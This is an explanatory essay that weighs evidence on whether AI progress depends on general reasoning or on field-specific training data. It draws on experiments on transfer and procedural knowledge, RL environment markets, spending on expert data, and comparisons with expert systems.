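# Does AI progress depend on general reasoning or on domain-specific data?

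## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Over the past few years, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become better at mathematics, programming, translation, science questions and office work at about the same time. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that developers are improving general reasoning, a single problem-solving ability that a model can use in fields where it has had no specific training. Another is that developers keep adding domain-specific data, meaning examples, tasks or feedback collected to make a model better in one field. Both explanations fit today's models fairly well, but they lead to different expectations about work for which nobody has yet collected data.

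### AlphaGo and GPT-3

AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, plays the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two kinds of neural network, one to judge board positions and one to choose moves. The networks were trained first on games between human experts and then on games that the program played against itself. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion by five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. But it could only play Go. Its input was a Go board and its output was a Go move, so nobody could even ask it a question about chess or French grammar.

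GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, had the opposite profile. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it dozens of tasks in plain text, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples before the question, and did no further training for any of them. GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right and about 25% of four-digit ones. On analogy questions from an old version of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, it scored 65.2%, compared with 57% for the average applicant. It answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia set correctly, beating a system that other researchers had trained on that set and equipped with an index of 21 million documents. On another set of factual questions it scored 29.9%, compared with 36.6% for a specially trained model. It could almost never spell a word backwards. Still, no earlier system had done passably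 at so many tasks without separate preparation for each. Until then, according to Brown and colleagues, the usual method was to retrain a language model for every new task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

The word "general" can describe a learning method or a trained model. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied one algorithm, a successor to AlphaGo called AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go. It reached superhuman play in all three with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. GPT-3, by contrast, did all its tasks with a single trained network. The dispute about AI progress concerns trained models. Even with a perfectly general learning method, a company could have to train a new model on new data for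 each field.

### How developers train a model

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model learns to assign a high probability to "Paris". GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the right answer. Developers track the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Brown and colleagues found that the loss fell smoothly as they used more computation, and that a lower loss came with better results on a broad range of language tasks. Pretraining does not target any one of those tasks, so it is the most natural place to look for a general ability.

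Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Suppose that a model writes twenty solutions to an equation and a program finds that three of them end in the right answer: training then makes the working in those three more likely in future. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training of this type, where a checker supplies the score. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the reward is

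$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where α is a fixed positive number. Training does not simply push the average reward as high as it will go. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual objective, which amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, typically the same model before RL began. The D term measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they assign to responses, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The second term keeps the model from losing what it learned earlier as it is trained to increase reward.

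A verifiable domain is a field in which a program can check reliably and with little effort whether an answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists five: mathematics, where algebra software or a proof checker can check answers; code, which a developer can run against tests; formal logic; factual questions with answers in a database; and games, which have a winner. The list leaves out much paid work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that the method applies only to outputs that someone can verify objectively, and that even then the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. For example, code can pass every test and still be badly designed.

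To use RL outside puzzles and exam questions, developers build RL environments. An RL environment is a simulated workplace, tool or problem set in which a model practises, with a rule for scoring its work. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around the field for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, give several examples. One is a copy of the Airbnb website, in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Another is a copy of Excel, in which it has to build a pivot table of revenue by region, which a program compares with a reference solution. A third is a software project with a bug, which the model has to fix so that the project's tests pass.

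The first RL tasks were in mathematics and code, and office work was the main growth area when Barber and Denain wrote. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a single task between $200 and $2,000. Some of that cost comes from getting the difficulty right. Common RL methods learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so a task that the model always fails or always solves gives no training signal. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. As models improve, tasks become too easy to be useful, and the supplier has to make harder ones.

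Transfer is improvement in one field caused by training in another. If practice on competition algebra made a model better at finding the flaw in a legal contract, that would be transfer. The main dispute is over how much transfer occurs. Barber and Denain quote one founder of an environment company who thought mathematics tasks were easy to make but improved other capabilities less than other tasks did. This is an impression rather than experimental evidence, but it shows that at least one supplier of training data does not take transfer for granted.

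A task is in distribution when it is similar enough to the training data that the model needs no new kind of generalisation. For a model trained on thousands of pivot tables, another pivot table is in distribution even if every figure in it is new. Most cases are harder to judge, since companies rarely publish what they train on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay on why models tend to improve on many tests at once, mentions this as an obstacle to testing how far ability generalises, because outsiders cannot tell which tasks would be unusual for a model without knowing what it was trained on.

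Brown and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-3. They searched its training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Its wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1. Both findings suggest calculation more than recall. But for their tests in general, they left open whether the model was learning a task from the examples in its prompt or recognising one from its training.

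### Three questions that people run together

"Does AI progress depend on general reasoning or on domain-specific data?" can be about at least three things: what ability a model's performance depends on, what input caused past improvement, or what input the next improvement will need.

Suppose a model fills in tax returns well. A researcher could test whether it can work from rules by inventing a tax code and checking whether the model still fills in returns correctly. If it can't, it was probably relying on similarities to returns it had already seen. Finding the cause of past improvement takes a different experiment. The developer would have to train the model again without one ingredient, such as the marked tax returns or the extra pretraining, and measure how much worse it did. For the next improvement, the question is whether better general training would teach a model that handles a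 salaried employee's return to handle a partnership's, or whether someone must first collect and mark many partnership returns.

The answers can differ for the same model. Practice on narrow tasks might produce a broad ability, in which case domain-specific data caused the improvement and the model gained general reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, holds something like this view. In a remark that Barber and Denain quote, he wrote that models trained on many verifiable tasks develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans. Conversely, general pretraining may account for most past gains while the next gains need specialist material, because public web pages rarely record how, for instance, an insurance office settles a disputed claim.

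For this reason, a fact that bears on one of the questions may not bear on another. AI companies spend heavily on specialised training data. Epoch AI counts this as evidence that each field needs separate work, but concedes that the spending is also compatible with excellent transfer between fields. A company might buy training environments for accounting because accounting skill has to come from accounting data, or because any demanding environment improves the whole model and accountants are good customers.

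### Data and domain-specific data

Everyone in this debate agrees that models need data, so the claim that progress depends on data is informative only if it specifies what kind. GPT-3's developers began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from the web and kept 570 gigabytes. They selected pages that resembled high-quality reference texts and removed near-duplicates. They then used their better sources more often, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages. These steps improved the data without favouring any profession or school subject, since a better filter for web text helps a model with history, chemistry and cookery alike.

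Training a model on ten thousand marked tax returns mainly helps it with tax returns. It may help a little with other forms or with arithmetic, but a developer who wants the model to read X-rays needs a new set of marked X-rays. A company pays for a filter once and gets some benefit in every field, including fields its staff never thought about, while its bill for marked examples grows with the number of fields. So a study showing that better data drove much of AI's past progress supports the case for field-by-field training only if that data was domain-specific.

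There is no sharp line between general reasoning and domain-specific data. Developers collect computer code to make models better at programming, but it may also teach step-by-step working that is useful for other tasks. Data is defined as domain-specific by the purpose for which it was collected. How far its benefits spread to other domains is called transfer, and can only be determined by measuring it.

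### The answers on offer

There are three main answers. The first is that progress comes from one general ability, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. The second is that abilities in different fields are largely independent, and they rise together only because customers want all of them and developers do the work for each. Epoch AI's essay calls these the "deep" and the "contingent" world. Patel's (2025) description of the laboratories in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* fits the contingent world, with a whole supply chain of companies building environments to teach models to use a web browser or to write financial models in Excel. The third answer is that enough varied training turns the contingent world into the deep one. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, accept that skills from reinforcement learning (RL)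 generalise poorly at present, and compare this with the state of language models before GPT-3. They expect that training across thousands of diverse environments would produce models able to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

Even if developers must pay to train models for each field separately, AI could still become broad. The writer Steve Newman, whom Epoch AI quotes, has asked how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution". With enough money, the industry might train models on most valuable office work, one task at a time, and those models would then look general to nearly everyone who used them. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this approach, but expects the improvement to last only as long as growth and investment fund it.

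Forecasters care because AI has advanced very quickly in verifiable domains, and how soon other fields follow depends on how much of that progress carries over. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) infers from the speed of progress in mathematics that AI will equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and from this that AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

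Two terms recur in such forecasts. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the definition is based on effects rather than test scores, breadth matters a great deal. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but changed little outside the world of Go. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Informed people disagree widely about whether to expect a takeoff to last decades or less than a year. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, one of the three Mechanize authors, gave a probability of about 20% that an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI ability, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the probability above 50%.

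## The case that one general ability drives progress

People who think a single general ability drives AI progress often begin with *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods which exploit more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge of a field, "and by a large margin". The reason is the falling price of computation. During a project of a few years, a researcher's computing power stays roughly the same, so adding expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a longer period, computers become far more powerful, and programs built around expert knowledge gain less from this than general methods do.

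The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but argues that it later holds progress back and that the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale.

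Sutton, however, argues against knowledge that programmers write in by hand. A company that trains a standard network on ten thousand marked tax returns writes no tax rules into it, so it follows Sutton's advice while depending entirely on domain-specific data. The essay is better evidence for general methods than for general models, although Sutton ends by asking for systems that can make their own discoveries instead of containing ours.

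Translation offers a more direct comparison, because both kinds of system are trained networks. For years the leading services used engines built only to translate. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems on recent texts, including news articles from February 2025 and a story that appeared online that April. Professional annotators marked the errors. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, which won in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, adds that large language models beat the dedicated engines Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex in every task. But general models are trained on a great deal of multilingual text, so these results show that broadly trained models beat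 models trained on little besides translation, but they don't compare reasoning with translation data.

### Learning algorithms that outgrow their first use

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes the related argument that improvements in AI methods spread because intelligence itself is general. He points out that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, to improve translation, and it then turned out to be very good at predicting ordinary text and generating images. His second example is reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers debugged them on high-school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them in many other fields.

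Patel was answering Cindy Wu, who had objected that Patel's earlier essay on automating AI research skipped the hard part. Wu thinks the hard part is turning a vague goal into a score that a model cannot cheat, and building the data and environments to go with it. Patel accepts that data is a big part of progress but argues that pretraining data has improved mainly through filtering and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in any other field.

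The transformer shows that one method can work in many fields, but not that one trained model can, since a transformer trained to translate still cannot draw. Reasoning models are a better example of general ability because a single trained model works in many fields. But developers have also added training in those fields, so we cannot tell from the history alone how much of the improvement came from training on school mathematics.

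We can avoid this difficulty by looking at models whose training has finished. In the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the OpenAI researcher says that reasoning models do better on "basically any reasoning benchmark" the longer they think. A model has the same training data whether it thinks for five seconds or five minutes, so the improvement must come from the extra thinking. This is good evidence for a problem-solving ability that works across many tests, but it doesn't show whether the model acquired that ability once or separately in each field.

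### Procedures and facts

Defenders of the view also cite the correlations between scores on different tests and the steady fall in pretraining loss. Neither shows what the shared ability would be. Defenders usually propose that a model learns reusable procedures, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking a result and abandoning an approach that fails, and combines them with facts it recalls or looks up. An engineer and a lawyer both break a question into smaller ones, and they differ mostly in the facts they need at each step.

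*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested the importance of four such habits with the number puzzle Countdown. Suppose a player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. The player works backwards from the target, notices that 32 is 8 × 4 (backward chaining) and sets out to make 8 from the other three numbers (subgoal setting). The player tries 30 − 25 − 3, sees that it gives 2 (verification) and drops it (backtracking). Then the player tries 30 − 25 + 3, which gives 8 and solves the puzzle.

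Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B from Alibaba and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, started with similarly low scores. After identical RL, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama 30%. Qwen had shown the four habits far more often before RL began. When the researchers gave Llama worked examples of the habits and repeated the RL, it matched Qwen. Examples with wrong answers but the right habits worked equally well, whereas filler text of the same length left Llama at roughly 30 to 35%. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on mathematical web pages selected and adapted to contain more of these habits. So a model can learn useful habits from material unrelated to Countdown, though this experiment measured the benefit only on Countdown.

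In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrid models to test what RL adds if the habits come before it. In each hybrid, a pretrained model wrote the text, and a reasoning model derived from it determined when to trigger a behaviour such as checking. To trigger a behaviour, the researchers added a fixed pattern of numbers to the pretrained model's internal activity. When the reasoning model had been trained purely by RL, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the pretrained and reasoning models, with interventions on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. When the reasoning model had learned by imitating another model's written solutions, they closed 11%. The researchers infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use procedures it already has, while imitation can teach it new ones.

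### Where the procedures come from

Pretraining is the obvious source. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to identify the documents responsible. The exact method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how its answer changed, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. They used an estimate called an influence function instead:

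$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,\theta^*)$$

Here *x* is a document, θ* denotes the model's trained parameters, and *f* is a score based on the probability the model assigns to an answer. The first factor describes how the answer's score responds to a change in the parameters, and the last describes how training on the document changes them. The matrix *H*, which measures the curvature of the training objective, corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter.

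Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents by how much they influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for mathematics tended to show a method, such as code that computes a slope. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others too.

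This is evidence that the models were not looking up stored answers, but it supports only a modest kind of generality. Influence mostly did not correlate between different types of problem, so a document that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic. The sample also covered only a small part of the pretraining text. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely, partly because answers that did appear in it had little influence.

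Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained models on sequences produced by simple rules, such as balanced brackets or sorted lists, which contain no facts. After practice on brackets, a small model's accuracy at finding an item in a long list rose from 10% to 98%. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, adding only 0.1 to 0.3% of such data improved later learning of English text, code and mathematics. When it replaced some of the original data, models reached the same loss with 55% of that data for English text, 67% for code and 86% for mathematics. Strings of brackets are not domain-specific data for English prose, so this is some of the clearest evidence that a model can learn procedures separately from subject matter. However, the best rule varied with the skill, with brackets helping recall and a different kind of sequence helping addition, which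 looks more like a set of small reusable abilities than a single large one.

Written instructions may also replace examples. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the source code of programs without showing it those programs being run. The model learned to work out their results about as well from one piece of code as from 100 worked examples. It also had to be trained on other programs with both their code and their results shown, and it was still less reliable than when the code was in its prompt. If the same holds outside programming, a manual could save a developer much of the cost of collecting demonstrations.

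The number of procedures matters as well. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) split existing solutions into 32 million short entries, each pairing a sub-problem with a method for tackling it, and let models look them up while answering. Models did better with these entries than with ordinary documents on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, and part of the gain came from the breadth of procedures. Many of the entries must overlap, but if a model benefits from millions of them, general reasoning may depend on a large stock of fairly specific methods as well as a few universal habits.

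### What reasoning can and cannot replace

A model that has the axioms of group theory and can carry out a few steps of algebra can prove the following theorem without having seen its proof or any similar theorem. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements, obeys a few axioms and has an identity element *e*, which leaves every other element unchanged. The theorem states that if every element combined with itself gives *e*, the order in which elements are combined does not matter. For any *a* and *b*, the element *ab* combined with itself gives *e*, so *abab* = *e*. Combining both sides with *a* on the left gives *bab* = *a*, since *aa* = *e*. Combining both sides with *b* on the right gives *ba* = *ab*, since *bb* = *e*.

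A haulage firm might send one customer's invoices on the 20th of the month because that customer's accountant once lost a batch that arrived later. If nobody wrote this down, everything a model could read about haulage, invoicing and accountants would fit the 25th equally well. A more intelligent model might guess that some such habit exists, or think to ask, but it could not deduce the date.

Information theory makes the difference precise. Let *X* be everything the model has to go on, *Y* the fact it needs, and *g*(*X*) whatever it concludes by reasoning. The data-processing inequality states that

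$$I(Y; g(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning can bring out information that is already in *X*, but it cannot add any. The axioms settle whether the theorem is true, so thinking is enough. They do so even when the thinking is very long: OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with 10,000 AI agents that worked for 88 hours. The haulage firm's date is not in *X* at all.

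Defenders of the general view can accept this and still deny that each firm needs its own training set. Someone could tell the model the invoice date in one sentence, and a good general reasoner would apply it from then on. On this view, a model needs access to the facts and the ability to use them after seeing them once or twice. Current models often lack that ability. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems but "can't be my video editor", and has long argued that weak learning abilities limit how useful such models are at work. Much of an editor's skill lies in knowing what a particular client likes, which a model mostly has to learn, as it would the invoice date, rather than deduce, as it would a theorem.

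### Could a very broad training set leave the same record?

Critics have a simpler explanation for most of this: developers may have trained models on examples similar to nearly everything people test. Models may have copied even their reasoning from training data. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that a handful of demonstrations can bring out strong reasoning only when the pretrained model already has the skill, which leaves open how much earlier data went into that skill.

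Reasoning models often write "wait" before they correct themselves, and some researchers took the word's spread during RL as a sign that models were discovering how to reflect. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through the training of openly published models. In one of them, OLMo-3, it was almost absent after pretraining but rose to about four uses per thousand tokens after a later stage whose data included written-out reasoning. Of 14 models that lacked the habit, 13 picked it up when developers trained them on such reasoning. So the most visible sign of reflection usually comes from the data, as the critics would expect.

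But the same study also supports the other side. In 18 RL runs on models that did not use the word, accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and the word still almost never appeared in 17 of them. Some of that rise may reflect better handling of the test's format, since at least one model started with a prompt that suited it badly. The rest suggests that a model can get better at mathematics without imitating the style of a careful thinker. Gandhi and colleagues had similarly noticed that Qwen stopped commenting on its errors late in training and just tried one solution after another.

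The best reply to the critics is that a model has far less to learn if it can learn procedures and facts separately. With 50 procedures and 1,000 fields, a model that had to learn each procedure afresh in each field would need examples of 50,000 combinations, while one that learned procedures and facts separately would have 1,050 things to learn. The more unusual the combinations users ask for, the less plausible it is that the training data covered them all. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) provides some direct evidence of separate learning. It reports that coding models represent what a program does separately from the language it is written in. After training on newly invented algorithms in Python alone, the models could use those algorithms in other programming languages. Because the algorithms were new, the models could not have seen them in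 those languages before. However, Python is much more similar to other programming languages than to contract law, so the result shows transfer only between closely related fields.

Open mathematical problems are stronger evidence for a general ability, because no training set contains their solutions. Patel recalls that when models began solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős earlier in 2026, sceptics could still say that nobody had seriously tried those problems and that similar solutions were already in the literature. Those objections are much harder to make about Navier–Stokes, which mathematicians had worked on for generations. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions, rather than only answer them. Critics also argue that mathematics is one of the fields in which developers have used RL longest,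 so a model can produce an entirely new proof and still owe its skill to years of mathematical training.

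## The case that each domain needs its own data

The opposing view starts from what developers do when a model is bad at something. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this process in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Ng accepts that language models are far more general than earlier programs, which he attributes to their training on the public web and the many topics it covers. But models still struggle to use simple websites reliably or to write in some styles that many human editors could pick up.

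Ng says developers fix such weaknesses field by field. To get sensible answers about a niche in healthcare, or good code in a particular programming language, a company's researchers may have to find or generate a large amount of text on that subject, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To build a model that can use a web browser, they may have to create many RL environments, each for a narrow set of tasks. Yet a typical person, who has read vastly less than a leading model, copes with a far wider range of tasks, perhaps because people keep learning from feedback.

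Ng still expects progress to stay rapid through piecemeal work and the limited generalisation that models do show. The essay describes how developers work but reports no experiment, so it does not show that the extra data was necessary.

OpenAI's recent history is consistent with Ng's account. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later stages of training, when companies add tasks for particular fields. However, OpenAI was also using far more computation for RL, and the gains could instead have come from a general skill that the model practised on mathematics and code.

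### What AI companies pay for expert work

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on training data, so most of the figures come from leaked plans and suppliers. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. In October 2025, the news site ForkLog reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments that year, rising to $8 billion by 2030.

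However, an investor's estimate in Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's actual spending on environments for coding and computer use at only tens of millions of dollars a year, under contracts signed in 2025. The estimate covers a narrower category, but even the three- to fivefold growth that Wing VC expected into 2026 would leave the total well below a billion dollars.

Suppliers' revenue is a better guide to what companies have bought. Surge, which sells labelled data, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dataconomy. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training tasks, has grown even faster. Its annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million that September (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and $2 billion in June 2026 (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*).

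Annualised figures project a recent rate of sales over a full year, so they exceed the money a growing company has taken in. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it, roughly $560 million, came from companies that make AI models. Mercor pays much of its revenue to the experts.

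Hourly rates have also risen. ForkLog reported in October 2025 that about a fifth of the contractors at Labelbox, another supplier, earned more than $90 an hour, and predicted that top experts would earn $150 to $250 within eighteen months. A year later, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In the early days, student-level knowledge was enough for this work.

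Companies still spend much more on computation than on domain-specific data. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and training in 2025. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computation for research in 2026, roughly double its 2025 figure. The $1 billion OpenAI planned to spend on experts and environments in 2025 was therefore about a tenth of its spending on computation for research that year. These proportions do not show how much the data matters, because a small part of a budget can still be indispensable.

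### Why the spending is evidence, and how strong it is

AI companies can test their own models in ways that outsiders cannot, and they keep buying training data for specific skills. Patel argued in December 2025 that teaching models to use Excel in advance would be pointless if they were about to learn on the job by themselves. A company that pays for such training anyway would seem not to expect that ability soon. But even a developer that expected models to learn on the job within two years might pay for the training, because it could quickly recover the cost by selling a model that can use Excel in the meantime.

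A more serious objection is that a company would also pay for data that transferred well, and might pay more for it. Suppose that a developer can buy a batch of practice tasks in field *d*. The purchase is worthwhile if

$$\sum_f v_f\,T_{df} > p_d$$

where *T*<sub>*df*</sub> is the improvement in field *f* caused by training on the batch, *v*<sub>*f*</sub> is what a unit of that improvement is worth to the developer, and *p*<sub>*d*</sub> is the cost of buying the batch and training on it. Strong transfer makes more terms of the sum positive, which raises the price that a developer should be willing to pay for, say, a batch of accounting tasks.

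What companies buy is more informative than how much they spend. If practice in any field improved all the others equally, developers would buy whichever tasks gave the most improvement for the money, regardless of profession. Mathematics would be an obvious choice, because its problems need answers but no simulated software. Yet one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that mathematics might be shrinking as a share of the market, while demand was growing for office tasks, which are expensive to set up. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product like Slack at around $300,000.

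The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* reports that developers are also teaching models to use particular products, including Salesforce's sales software, Zendesk's customer-support software and Cerner's health-records software. This suggests that skills learned on one kind of task transfer only weakly to others, but it isn't conclusive. A model that already solves nearly every available mathematics problem learns little from more of them, and a new kind of task may teach it something general. Some buyers of training tasks do look for common skills. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble each other and draw on the same abilities.

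The best evidence would be measurements of *T* itself, and developers are starting to make them. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, AI companies there offer 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of how a user behaved in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a task. At the lower rates, an order of 10,000 records costs 10 to 30 million yuan. Buyers have therefore begun to calculate their return by ablation, training a model with and without the data and comparing the results. They have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. If a company ran the same comparison on tests in other fields, it would learn how far the data's benefits transferred, but it would have little reason to share the results with competitors.

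In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), goes further, writing that demand for domain-specific knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Mercor sells that knowledge, and Foody made the claim while announcing that the company had raised $750 million. Growing demand would count against the general view if companies needed more data for each field as models improved. But Mercor's revenue would also grow if companies needed less data for each field but entered many more fields, and the published figures do not separate the two.

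### Expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers hoped to build useful AI by writing down what specialists knew. Programmers interviewed doctors or engineers and entered their knowledge into programs called expert systems, usually as rules such as "if a patient has certain symptoms and a certain test result, suspect a certain infection." Rules for diagnosing infections could not be used to repair engines, so each new subject meant starting again with new specialists.

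Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, calls today's purchases of expert work a large-scale repeat of that era. Programmers used to turn experts' thinking into code, and now developers train models to imitate many worked examples that experts supply. Millidge credits better data with much of recent AI progress, but argues that a model that needs carefully made demonstrations and environments for one skill after another probably lacks the core ability to learn that a truly general AI would have. Millidge thought that covering every human skill this way would likely be very slow and inordinately expensive, and would be unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

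The comparison with expert systems is fair about where the knowledge comes from and the cost of paying people for it subject by subject, but it is less apt about how the machine uses that knowledge. An expert system could apply only the rules it contained, and its builders could use only what specialists managed to put into words. A trained model starts with everything it learned in pretraining. It can also pick up habits that an accountant follows without being able to explain them, and can often handle a case that lies between two examples. The failure of expert systems to extend beyond their rules therefore does not show that trained models will fail in the same way.

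### How often a model has seen something

Some of the best-known experimental evidence for this side comes from image models. The usual tests of these models were called "zero-shot" because the models had not been trained specifically on the test categories. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao and colleagues asked whether the models had nevertheless seen those categories often during pretraining. They searched training sets of about 3 million to 400 million captioned images and counted how many examples had each concept, such as a bird species or aircraft type, in both the picture and the caption. They then compared the counts with performance on 17 datasets for image classification and two for matching pictures to text, and ran similar comparisons for models that generate images.

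Performance on a concept rose with the logarithm of its frequency:

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

where *n* is the number of training examples that contain the concept, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Suppose that *b* is 10 percentage points. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 then adds 10 points, and adding another 10 takes 10,000 examples. Each equal gain costs ten times as much data as the last.

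This relationship makes targeted collection attractive. If a training set of 400 million images includes 100 of a rare bird, a developer could improve the model's recognition of that bird by making the entire set ten times larger, which means finding another 3.6 billion images. Collecting 900 more pictures of the bird should give about the same improvement. The larger set would also improve recognition of every other concept, but a customer who only wanted to identify the bird would have no reason to pay for that.

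This result is now mainly of historical interest for the debate about reasoning, because the models it covered recognised or drew things without first working through a problem. For language models, the contrast that Ruis and colleagues found between factual and mathematical questions suggests that frequency may limit what a model knows more than what it can work out. Identifying a rare bird depends on this kind of knowledge, and so does much of a specialist's expertise in insurance or shipping law.

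### Excellent at whatever people can turn into a test

In September 2026, Patel asked for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Millidge described a world of domain-specific AI, in which AI becomes extremely good at everything that people put into a benchmark or an RL environment, but a gap remains between those simulations and real work. In this scenario, people keep expecting the next achievement to change everything, as they once did with chess, but each one has less effect than they expected.

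Millidge once compared the data industry to expert systems but thinks it is unlikely to hit the same limit, because RL already produces some generalisation in practice. That would happen only if broader generalisation proved extremely difficult and researchers also failed at continual learning, meaning a model's ability to keep learning from experience after its initial training.

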